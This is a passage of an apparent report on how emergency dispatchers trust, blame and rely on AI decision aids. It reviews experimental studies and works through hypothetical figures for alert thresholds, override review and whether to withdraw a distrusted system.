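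The extra generalising disappeared when a person oversaw the second algorithm. After reading about a failed algorithm, participants rated the likelihood of mistakes at 5.39 for another algorithm working alone and 4.30 for one that advised a human decision-maker. But they were predicting whether the final decision would be wrong, so they may have distrusted the second algorithm just as much and counted on the human to catch its errors. In a dispatch centre, that human is the dispatcher, who could still rely less on an AI tool after learning that another algorithm had failed.

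Participants in these experiments predicted failures, and in three of the experiments they also rated how likely they would be to apply for a public service. None of the experiments measured reliance. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", people who had or were expecting children averaged 3.97 for family benefits after reading about a failed algorithm and 2.93 after reading about a failed employee. A city could lose applicants this way even if its own system worked well, but participants rated only what they thought they would do.

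### Knowing why an aid fails

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies at Cameron University in Oklahoma, in which students searched slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with help from an automated aid. The students at first considered the aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

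Knowing the cause of an error is useful if it helps people predict the next one. A dispatcher who learns that the software often fails when a television is on in the background can check its advice on those calls and rely on it more on others. But she may also feel better about the software because its errors now make sense to her. To tell the difference, the centre would have to track how often she follows the software's advice on noisy and quiet calls separately. If she follows it more often on both, the explanation has probably reassured her without helping her spot errors.

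Explanations may affect use more than they affect stated trust. TU Dortmund describes an online experiment in which 261 people used conversational AI agents that failed and then either gave an explanation or responded with an apology or follow-up question. Both approaches restored stated trust to a similar degree, but people who received explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the agent. This is evidence about behaviour, but people can keep using a system without following its advice when it is right.

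### Sharing responsibility with an AI

People don't always blame the machine, even when blaming it would clear them. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments about mistakes in bank lending. Participants read about a human employee teamed with either an AI or a second employee. An audit found the team at fault, but the story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between the two.

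| Experiment and mistake | Whom participants judged | Points for that person beside an AI | Points beside a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people), discrimination | Themselves | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 (602 people), falsified finances | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2, filing error | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 (296 people), unaffordable loans | Themselves | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
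| 4 (601 people), discrimination | An employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4, discrimination | Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The human received 7 to 13 more points when the partner was an AI. (The largest difference is 14 in the paper's summary table, but 13 based on the averages in its text.) The shift appeared even when participants were judging themselves, and it was about as large for a filing error as for falsified finances.

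Participants still protected themselves somewhat. In the fourth experiment, they gave themselves 55.6 responsibility points when paired with an AI, but gave another employee in the same position 64.1. In the first, they gave the AI 52 of the 100 points. The experiments therefore show that people assign less responsibility to an AI partner than to a human one, but not that they always blame themselves more than the AI.

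Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the shift to perceived autonomy, meaning how independently each team member seemed able to act. Participants in the second experiment thought the employee had more autonomy relative to an AI than relative to a colleague. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for about 5.3 points of a 12.2-point shift. But the researchers measured perceived autonomy without varying it, so some participants may have held the employee responsible first and then rated him as more autonomous to match. The studies also weren't preregistered. Later experiments found that neither a threat to people's self-worth nor their beliefs about the AI's mental abilities explained the shift.

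The shift may not be a mistake, because responsibility can include an obligation to explain what happened and put it right, which an employee can meet and current software can't. Nyilasy and colleagues, however, regard an even split as the rational answer, since the story gave no reason to blame either member.

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer had volunteers work in pairs, with one using an automated aid to make decisions and the other watching. The users tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limitations. The observers gave too little weight to the system's capabilities when they judged how responsible the user was. A dispatcher and her supervisor could therefore review the same missed arrest in good faith and disagree about whether she or the software had failed.

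### Who is blamed, and by whom

Other experiments seem to contradict the bank studies. *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information on citizens' blame* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025), a survey experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, found that people blamed government authorities less for errors caused by AI or AI-assisted decisions than for human errors. *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions* (Mei, Cannon and colleagues, 2025) asked a representative sample of 988 UK residents about failures in air traffic control and driving. Respondents blamed the AI more than the human both when the AI was only a tool and when it was in full control. They blamed the human more when the human was supervising an AI "trainee" and failed to step in.

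The findings conflict less than they seem to, because participants were judging different parties. The Chinese citizens judged a government from outside, whereas the bank participants judged one employee, sometimes themselves. People could blame a city less for an AI-assisted error but blame its dispatcher more.

The studies also measured blame differently. In the bank studies, any points that participants took from the AI went to the employee. Mei and colleagues asked for separate ratings, and in air traffic control both the controller and the AI received about 7 out of 10 or more, so blaming the AI didn't excuse the controller. They also compared a human with the AI he worked with, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human who worked with an AI to one who worked with a colleague. A dispatcher could therefore get less blame than her software for a missed cardiac arrest, but more than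 if she and a colleague had missed it together.

This doesn't explain every difference. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) also asked citizens to judge public organisations. Their 2,483 Dutch respondents did not hold the organisations less responsible for algorithmic discrimination than for human discrimination. People may be less willing to excuse discrimination than an ordinary administrative error, and the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal may also have made respondents less forgiving of public bodies that use algorithms. Respondents assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself, which gives a city that fears blame an incentive to buy one from a company.

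Mei and colleagues also asked how much people trusted each operator after learning that someone had fixed the cause of the failure. In air traffic control, trust fell by about 1.5 points for the human and 1.3 for the AI. They write in their discussion that the AI lost more trust, but these figures show a slightly larger drop for the human. Even after a failure, respondents trusted the human more than they had trusted the AI before one.

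### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame when a largely automated system fails. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, blame centred on the operators or pilots, although the design of the system had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

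A dispatch centre could put its staff in the same position by telling them every decision is theirs while giving them only a few seconds to check the advice. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a health insurance case in which human control is contested. The lawsuit alleges that an algorithm used by UnitedHealth Group wrongly denied care to elderly patients. The company denies wrongdoing and says the algorithm was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. Whether the reviewers had real control would depend on how much time and information they had, and on whether they could disagree with the algorithm without trouble.

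Elish based the idea on case histories, which show that people can be blamed this way but not how often it happens. The UK respondents blamed an AI tool more than the controller using it, so the operator doesn't always take most of the blame. Blaming the operator can also be fair. A dispatcher who had time to ask about a patient's breathing but didn't is partly responsible for a missed cardiac arrest, whatever the software showed. The term fits best when a person had much less control than her job title implies. It doesn't predict how she will use the software afterward, because fear of blame can make her rely on it more or less.

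### Which experiments measured later reliance

How much people blame a system for an error is a poor predictor of whether they will keep relying on it. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which people judged harm caused by an algorithm less harshly than harm caused by a human, as well as studies in which errors reduced reliance on algorithms more than reliance on humans. People can stop using a system even though they forgive its error, or keep following its advice after blaming it for a bad outcome because nothing better is available.

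| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Later reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Online volunteers | Division of responsibility | No |
| Tao and colleagues | Chinese citizens | Blame for government | No |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Dutch citizens | Responsibility of public organisations | No |
| Mei and colleagues | UK residents | Blame and stated trust | No |
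| Longoni and colleagues | US residents, mostly members of the public | Predicted failures and intention to apply for services | No |
| Goulas and colleagues | Education experts | Correction of a wrong score | No, only reliance on the score in front of them |
| *Apologizing artificial intelligence* | Study participants | Weight given to advice, and confidence in it | Yes |
| *The role of trust in automation reliance* | US students | Trust and reliance | Yes |
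| TU Dortmund | Online participants | Stated trust and continued use | Partly, because it measured use but not whether people followed the right advice |

None of these experiments involved working dispatchers. The three that measured later reliance or use come closest to testing the full sequence from explanation to behavior, because researchers gave participants an explanation and then recorded their actions. But a dispatcher usually has to work out her own explanation, often from incomplete information and after talking to colleagues. Even a good explanation from the supplier may have little effect if she has already settled on a different one.

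### Comparing staff explanations with the actual cause

After an AI error that its dispatchers know about, a centre can ask each of them what they think caused it, whether they expect it to happen again, and on which kinds of call. It should ask before announcing the technical findings, because otherwise dispatchers may repeat those findings instead of giving their own explanations.

Killoran and Park suggest three categories for how people blame AI. "Ignorance" covers complaints that nobody knows how the system works, "diminished control" covers complaints that it left people no choice, and "condemnation" covers complaints that it did something unacceptable. These categories could help a centre sort written comments, although Killoran and Park proposed them in an opinion article and didn't test them on staff. The categories also leave out stability, meaning whether the person expects the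 error to happen again. A dispatcher may write that the software put a life at risk without saying whether she expects a repeat, so the centre has to ask her.

The next step is to check whether reliance changed on the calls that the error could affect. In an invented example, a dispatch centre's software gave bad advice because machine translation dropped the word "not", and the story spread through the centre. In the month before, dispatchers followed 90% of recommendations, whether right or wrong. In the month after, they followed 70%, on both English and translated calls. The number of recommendations was the same in both months.

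| Calls | Recommendations | Right advice rejected, before and after | Wrong advice followed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950 right, 50 wrong | 95, then 285 | 45, then 35 |
| Translated | 140 right, 60 wrong | 14, then 42 | 54, then 42 |

Dispatchers reacted to a translation fault as if it affected the whole system. On English calls, they rejected 190 more correct recommendations and followed only 10 fewer wrong ones. On translated calls, they rejected 28 more correct recommendations and followed 12 fewer wrong ones. If following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, their caution was a net benefit on translated calls but did much more harm than good on English ones.

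Their answers can help explain why. If most of them said that the software was generally unreliable, they probably misunderstood the cause, and the centre should tell them which calls the fault affects. If they correctly blamed translation but still followed less advice on English calls, they may be afraid of being the next person to follow bad advice, or the centre may have changed its rules that month. Comparing them with a team that used the same software but hadn't yet heard about the error would help separate the error's effect from that of other changes.

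## Correcting overtrust and undertrust: alerts, displays, training and override rules

The dispatchers in the translation example needed to know which calls the fault affected. Many remedies are less specific and raise or lower reliance on all advice, good or bad. That can help if staff clearly trust the system too much or too little. If staff follow good and bad advice about equally often, they need help telling the two apart, which is harder to provide.

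| What the centre finds | Remedy to try | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore most alerts, and most alerts are false | Raise the alert threshold | The software misses more emergencies |
| Staff follow shaky advice as readily as solid advice | Show how uncertain each piece of advice is | Staff ignore the figure, or lose trust in all the advice if the figure is wrong |
| Staff accept advice without looking at the evidence | Ask for their own judgement first | They cling to their first answer, and calls take longer |
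| Staff override good advice out of habit | Tell them how past overrides turned out | They stop overriding bad advice too |
| Staff have never seen the software fail | Practise with wrong advice | They come to expect failures too often |
| Staff follow bad advice to avoid an interview | Review followed advice as well as overrides | Reviewers have less time for each case |

### Setting the alert threshold

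A cardiac arrest model estimates the probability of an arrest on each call, and someone has to set the threshold for an alert. Suppose dispatchers at a hypothetical dispatch centre miss 200 arrests a year without the software. The table counts only alerts on calls where the dispatcher doesn't already suspect an arrest. The last two columns show the net benefit of acting on every alert, measured in false alarms avoided.

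| Threshold | Arrests found | Arrests still missed | False alarms | Net benefit if one arrest found is worth 50 false alarms | Net benefit if it is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | 80 | 6,000 | 0 | −2,400 |
| Medium | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| High | 60 | 140 | 400 | 2,600 | 1,400 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 40 more arrests and adds 1,600 false alarms, or 40 for each extra arrest. That is worthwhile if the centre would accept 50 false alarms to find one more arrest, but not if it would accept only 30. Going from medium to low adds 200 false alarms for each extra arrest, which is too many in either case. The centre should keep lowering the threshold only while each step adds fewer false alarms per extra arrest than it would accept.

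At the low threshold, one alert in 51 is right overall, which exactly meets the action threshold for a ratio of 50 to 1. This average is misleading, because only one in 201 of the alerts added by the low threshold is right.

The right ratio depends on what an alert makes the dispatcher do. A centre could therefore show a discreet prompt to ask again about the patient's breathing when the probability is low, and a conspicuous alert when it is high.

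These figures assume that dispatchers act on every alert. They might instead act on 90% of alerts at the high threshold but only 50% at the medium one, because more frequent false alarms have made them less responsive. Raising the threshold from medium to high would then increase the number of cardiac arrests found from 50 to 54, even though the software flags fewer, and cut needless responses from 1,000 to 360. Whether real dispatchers would respond this way is unknown, because the Copenhagen trial used only one threshold. A centre could find out by alternating two thresholds for a few months, as long as it tells staff that the absence of an alert is less reassuring at the higher threshold.

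### Acting automatically on high-confidence advice

In Sweden, nearly all the estimated loss from overrides came from cases where staff overrode high-confidence advice. One response would be to let the software act on high-confidence advice by itself and leave other decisions to staff. The high-confidence decisions would then be automated, unless staff could stop each action before it took effect.

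Suppose the software has high confidence in 600 recommendations, of which 570 are right. If staff reviewed them, they would correct 10 of the 30 wrong ones but reject 40 of the 570 right ones. Acting on all 600 automatically would therefore give 30 more correct decisions than review. But if acting on a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the review prevents 50 units of harm and causes 40, so the centre should keep it. The centre can reduce the harm of automatic action by automating steps that are easy to reverse, such as reserving an ambulance that the dispatcher can release.

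Automatic action also leaves staff with cases in which the software is less accurate. The software is right 85% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time in the 400 cases staff still handle. A dispatcher who judges it by its overall accuracy will overtrust it in those cases.

### Ranges for ambulance travel times

Dispatch software usually gives one travel time for each ambulance, so a dispatcher can't tell a reliable estimate from an unreliable one. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) calculated ranges for these estimates using 20,738 ambulance trips in Skåne, southern Sweden. Their simplest method sets some past trips aside, measures the model's error on each, and finds the margin that covers 90% of those errors. That margin was 8.8 minutes, so an estimate of 36 minutes becomes a range of about 27 to 45.

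Showing the uncertainty in arrival estimates can help a dispatcher who needs an ambulance to arrive within 12 minutes. In one example, the software predicts that ambulance A will arrive in 10 minutes, give or take 5, and ambulance B in 11 minutes, give or take 1. If the dispatcher saw only the 10 and the 11, she would send A. But if the ranges cover 90% of trips and the errors follow a bell curve, A has about a 75% chance of arriving in time and B has 95%. Showing her those two percentages would probably help more than showing the ranges, which she would have to convert in her head.

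A range can itself encourage overtrust if it is too narrow. The fixed margin covered 89% of all trips but only about 83% of the longest quarter. Another method, which adjusts the range to each trip, covered 89% to 92% of trips in every distance group. But its ranges averaged about 21 minutes wide, so two ambulances with similar estimates would usually have overlapping ranges. If dispatchers see this overlap on every call, they may start to ignore the ranges, much as the Swedish dispatchers made no use of the colours that marked the model's confidence. A centre could show the uncertainty only when it might change which ambulance to send.

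No dispatcher has yet used these ranges, and only 11% of the trips were emergencies. Abid and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to pick out estimates for a person to review, and they call for a study of how it affects dispatchers' decisions.

### When the confidence figure is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 online volunteers identify US cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. When its stated confidence was too high or too low, only about a quarter of the volunteers noticed. An overconfident AI led them to accept more wrong advice, and an underconfident one led them to reject more right advice. In both cases the AI improved their accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with 12 when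 its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

Telling people about the problem did not solve it. In a second experiment, another 126 volunteers learned at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate about itself, and received feedback on ten practice photographs. About three quarters could then recognise a wrong confidence figure. With the overconfident AI, measured over-reliance fell from 41% to 32%, but measured under-reliance rose from 73% to 80%. The gain in accuracy was 8 points, not significantly better than before. Volunteers had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. With the underconfident AI, the warning did not significantly change over-reliance or under-reliance.

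This comparison uses two separate experiments, so it is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. It still suggests that a centre should correct a wrong confidence figure instead of warning staff about it. If advice marked 80% is right 70% of the time, the supplier can change the display to 70%. The centre should check the figure separately for each kind of call.

### Explanations and judging first

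Explanations help most when they make advice quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. An alert that highlights the caller's words "he's sort of snoring" meets this condition because the dispatcher can immediately ask about the noise, but a list of a dozen weighted risk factors does not. Explanations of various kinds had already failed to help Dutch police officers.

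The right way to correct overtrust depends on why someone followed bad advice. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish between people who never looked at the contrary evidence and people who saw it but deferred to the system anyway. Highlighting the caller's words may help a dispatcher who didn't look, but it will do little for one who heard the patient talking and still treated the call as a cardiac arrest because the software flagged it as one. She needs reason to believe that her own evidence can outweigh the software's, and that her supervisor will agree. The paper also cites research in which automation bias tended to be stronger when a system recommended a specific action than when it only supported the person's analysis. "Possible cardiac arrest: check breathing" may therefore be a safer message than "Send two vehicles".

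Another approach is to delay the advice so that people think for themselves first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, known as cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

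| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Delaying the advice reduced over-reliance, but participants still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people without AI. The delay also didn't significantly change overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 67% of the time with delayed advice and 72% with immediate advice. The delay seems to have replaced some over-reliance with under-reliance. That would be appropriate for Seattle's nurse-line prompts, where following wrong advice is the more dangerous error, but not for cardiac-arrest alerts.

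The three versions didn't differ significantly, so there is no evidence that asking for a full answer works better than adding a button. Participants also found the delayed designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduce over-reliance the most are often frustrating to use. A busy dispatcher might enter any code just to reach the advice.

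Later evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice could also strengthen confirmation bias. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists were more willing to accept AI triage advice that matched their own judgement. A call-taker who has already decided that a patient fainted may find it harder to accept an alert for cardiac arrest.

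### How much work an override takes

Software can unintentionally discourage overrides, for example if following the advice takes one click and overriding it opens a form. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions reports. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They corrected the AI less often than the other half and accepted more of its wrong figures.

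The extra work did not reduce their accuracy, though. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and scored 68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to mark an error. The difference was not significant after adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other factors. Making overrides more laborious evidently made people less willing to override the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them. A dispatch centre could similarly let dispatchers override advice with a single key and add the details after the call. It could also add a confirmation step where its records show that most overrides are mistakes, as they may be for high-confidence advice. That step would also prevent some good overrides, so the centre should count good and mistaken overrides before and after adding it.

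Participants with a low opinion of AI caught more of its errors and were more accurate overall. This is weak evidence that dispatchers should be more sceptical, because four of the seven AI figures that counted towards the results were wrong. If software is right 95% of the time, the same scepticism could easily cause more errors than it prevents. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference, which suggests that they could not have caught some errors by trying harder.

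### Practising with software that fails

Dispatchers may know that software makes mistakes but never have had to catch one. In 2008 the psychologists Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey studied 24 people using an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though many checks were still incomplete. The study was small, and people who check more don't necessarily reject more wrong advice.

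Practice should include failures that are hard to spot. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of figures with a typing mistake, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the reporting rules. A similar error in dispatch would be a plausible recommendation to send a dizzy patient to the nurse line when the cause is a stroke. Trainers should also include calls in which the advice is right and the dispatcher's first impression is wrong, or staff will learn only to distrust the system. If a third of the recommendations in practice calls are wrong, trainers should tell staff how much rarer errors are in real calls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among possible remedies for automation bias.

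*Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a training system at Nashville's emergency communications department in which a language model plays the caller and software checks whether the trainee followed the protocol. In six months, 190 people used it in 1,120 sessions. The system doesn't teach trainees when to rely on advice, but a centre could add both correct and incorrect alerts to similar simulations to teach this.

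The trainees could report errors in the software's assessment. When quality-assurance staff checked these reports against recordings and logs, 28% of the supposed errors were the trainees' own mistakes. One trainee had asked for an address but never verified it, and believed she had done enough. Chen and Ma attribute these reports to stress, although recordings can show only that a report was wrong, not why the trainee made it. A supervisor who accepts every report may ask the supplier to change software that was right, but dismissing them all will mean missing real faults.

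### Feedback on past decisions

Telling people whether each decision was right may not be enough to improve their reliance on AI. In the city-photograph experiments, when the AI's confidence was accurate, volunteers who got feedback on ten practice tasks followed wrong advice and rejected right advice about as often as those who got none. Ten tasks may be too few, and the feedback did not show which photographs the AI tends to get wrong.

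Dispatchers would probably find it more useful to see how often overrides were right for each type of call and each reason given. One dispatcher rarely has enough overrides of each type for a reliable figure, so the centre should pool results across the team and use individual cases as examples.

The tone of feedback matters too. At first, Nashville's trainees received long lists of what they had missed. After the software began to mention what they had done well, the share who completed the most complex sessions rose from 76% to 89%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to the system may have contributed.

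### Reviewing followed advice as well as overrides

Reviewing only overrides encourages staff to follow the advice just to avoid review, and it leaves most over-reliance undetected. A centre can remove this incentive without extra work by using some of its reviews for decisions where staff followed the advice. The choice of calls matters because, as Chen and Ma report, manual quality assurance covers fewer than 10% of 911 calls.

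Suppose staff followed 900 recommendations last month and overrode 100, and reviewers have time for 100 cases. They pick 50 of each at random.

| Decision | Total | Reviewed | Errors found | Cases each review stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 900 | 50 | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| Overridden | 100 | 50 | 15 | 2 | 30 |

Scaled up to the whole month, the reviews suggest that over-reliance caused about 90 errors and under-reliance about 30. The reviewers found three times as many errors among the overrides, so a manager who looked only at the sample counts would tell staff to override less. The estimate of 90 is very rough, because five errors in 50 cases could mean anywhere from about 30 to 200 in the month. Several months of reviews would narrow that range. Calls without an alert need a separate sample.

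Staff should record a reason whether they follow the software's advice or override it, and both should take equal effort. If only overrides require a reason, the extra work slightly discourages disagreement. One option is a short list that appears after the call, with choices such as "I had information the software lacked", "I agreed with the advice" and "I wasn't sure, so I followed it". The third choice is especially useful because it shows where staff are deferring to the software without a view of their own, but they will choose it honestly only if it doesn't get them into trouble.

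Before reviewers look at the outcome, they should judge what the dispatcher could have known. They should also apply the same standard to following advice and rejecting it, and ask a dispatcher who followed wrong advice what she checked, just as they would ask one who rejected right advice.

### The EU AI Act and professional standards

Some of these remedies will soon have a legal basis in the European Union. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is meant to "evaluate and classify emergency calls", or to dispatch or prioritise police, firefighters or medical aid, according to the European Emergency Number Association's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*. Centres may still use such systems, but they and their suppliers have to meet extra requirements. Systems that assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits are also high-risk, according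 to the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. It doesn't mention the opposite tendency, to reject good advice. A centre could meet the requirement and still have serious problems with reliance, partly because awareness isn't always enough. In the second city-photograph experiment, most volunteers knew that their AI's confidence was wrong and still made no better use of its advice.

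These rules do not apply yet. An amending law that postpones them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date for emergency-call and dispatch systems as 2 December 2027. Most of the technical standards for compliance are still in development. Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes. Practice with failing software would be more useful for this than a general course on AI.

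Chen and Ma cite two US professional standards, one on minimum training and one on quality assurance, from NENA and APCO, another association for emergency communications staff. Both date from 2015, three years before the Copenhagen trial began. A centre that follows them will have a system for reviewing calls, but it will probably have to write its own rules on how many of the reviewed calls should be ones where staff followed the AI's recommendation.

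## Deciding whether to keep, repair or withdraw a system after it loses trust

A dispatch centre can change its alerts, training and review rules and still find that staff don't want to use the software. People can lose trust in software that works as well as ever, so withdrawing it may be a mistake. But staff sometimes notice a real fault before anyone measures it, in which case keeping the software may be worse. Before deciding, a manager needs to know whether accuracy fell or only trust did, what would replace the system, whether the supplier or the centre can repair the cause, who has the authority to withdraw it, and whether staff can still work without it. The order matters because there is little point in debating who has authority before anyone has checked the system's advice.

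### Whether accuracy fell or only trust did

The software's log contains every recommendation, including those that staff rejected. The centre can sample recommendations from before and after the loss of trust and score both samples against what happened to the callers. It shouldn't rely on counting the errors it already knows about, because a loss of trust changes how many errors are discovered.

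Suppose software recommends the nurse line for 1,000 callers a month and is wrong for 50 of them in both April and October. In between, a caller's death makes the news and staff become wary of the software. When a dispatcher overrides a recommendation, an ambulance crew sees the patient and the centre learns whether the software was wrong, but when she follows a wrong recommendation, the centre finds out only one time in ten.

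| | April | October |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff overrode | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff followed | 30 | 10 |
| Of those followed, errors the centre discovers | 3 | 1 |
| All errors the centre knows about | 23 | 41 |

The number of known errors nearly doubles although the software is no worse, so the staff's distrust has produced evidence that seems to justify it. The centre can avoid this by following up a random sample of all recommendations each month, whatever the dispatcher decided. It would need about 430 outcomes from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%. Collecting these could take a small centre several months.

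If accuracy did fall, the supplier can run a few hundred old recordings through both the April and October versions of the software. If the October version gives worse advice on the same calls, that suggests an update caused the drop. If both versions give the same advice, the calls have probably changed, perhaps because a new group of residents has moved in. The supplier can run this test only if it keeps old versions, so the contract should require it to keep them.

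### Comparing the system with its replacement

An inaccurate system can still be better than what would replace it. The centre therefore needs to know how staff perform without the advice, ideally from shifts in which the software records its recommendations but doesn't show them to staff. Suppose such shifts suggest that dispatchers working alone would send 380 needless ambulances to these 1,000 callers and wrongly transfer 20 people to the nurse line. As in the earlier examples, a wrong transfer does as much harm as 20 needless ambulances.

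| | Needless ambulances | Wrong transfers | Total harm, in needless ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the software, as staff used it in April | 80 | 30 | 680 |
| With the software, as staff used it in October | 360 | 10 | 560 |
| Without the software | 380 | 20 | 780 |

On these figures the loss of trust did some good, because wary dispatchers caught more of the dangerous errors. But if a wrong transfer does less harm than 14 needless ambulances, the dispatchers' reliance in April was better. The software as staff now use it is better than no software, however the two harms are weighed. A manager who looked only at ambulance journeys would see 360 needless journeys with the software and 380 without it, and might well conclude that it does nothing.

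The comparison should also include the price and the attention the prompts take up. If the alternative is another company's product, the centre should test that product on its own calls too, because otherwise it would be comparing known faults with unknown ones.

### Repairing the cause

If the software is accurate and staff reject good advice, the remedies short of withdrawal come first. If the software is at fault, the centre needs the supplier to identify the cause and give a date for the repair. When the fault affects only some calls, such as translated ones, the centre can turn off advice on those calls and keep it on the rest. It can also hide the advice from staff but keep recording it, so the supplier can test a repair on live calls without exposing patients to bad advice.

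The centre should write down in advance what error rate would justify showing the advice again, and the date when it will give up. Otherwise it can treat every disappointing test as a reason to wait for the next update. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, Chappidi and Singh (2026) similarly recommend that guidance for developers prompt organisations to set out the conditions for returning to an abandoned system.

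### Who can withdraw the system

A shift supervisor needs the power to turn the advice off at once, because a centre that is sending ambulances to the wrong places can't wait for a committee. Permanent withdrawal involves contracts, budgets and public policy, so the officials responsible for those should decide on it. The medical director should advise them on harm to patients, and whoever bought the system should not be the only one to evaluate it.

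Many organisations seem to have no procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with an AI system. Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who worked on AI systems in various industries, and most of those who described a case reported no specific process for this decision. Respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, and five that their organisations continued to develop but that they thought should have been abandoned, including one to detect disease outbreaks. The survey is small and has no findings specific to dispatch, but it suggests that organisations also keep systems they should drop.

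### Staff who are out of practice

People who have worked with AI advice for years may do worse without it than they did before they had it. The best recent evidence is a study of doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). In examinations without the software, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop.

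Skills may not decline evenly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. Their control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they often had trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. A dispatcher might likewise remember how to coach chest compressions but struggle to keep track of 30 ambulances without a system that suggests which one to send.

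Neither study tested dispatchers, so a centre should measure the loss of skill in its own staff. If each dispatcher works one shift in 20 without the system's advice, they stay in practice and the centre gets the figures on unaided work that it needs for the decision. Newer staff may never have done the job unaided, so they will need full training in it rather than a refresher. If staff have already lost the skill, the centre should withdraw the system in stages, starting with quiet shifts, unless the advice is dangerous.

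### London, 1992

On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service moved its whole control room to a new computer-aided dispatch system. The software tracked the ambulances, found the best one for each incident and sent the details to a terminal in the cab. It used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but controllers and crews faced the same problem of whether to trust its choices.

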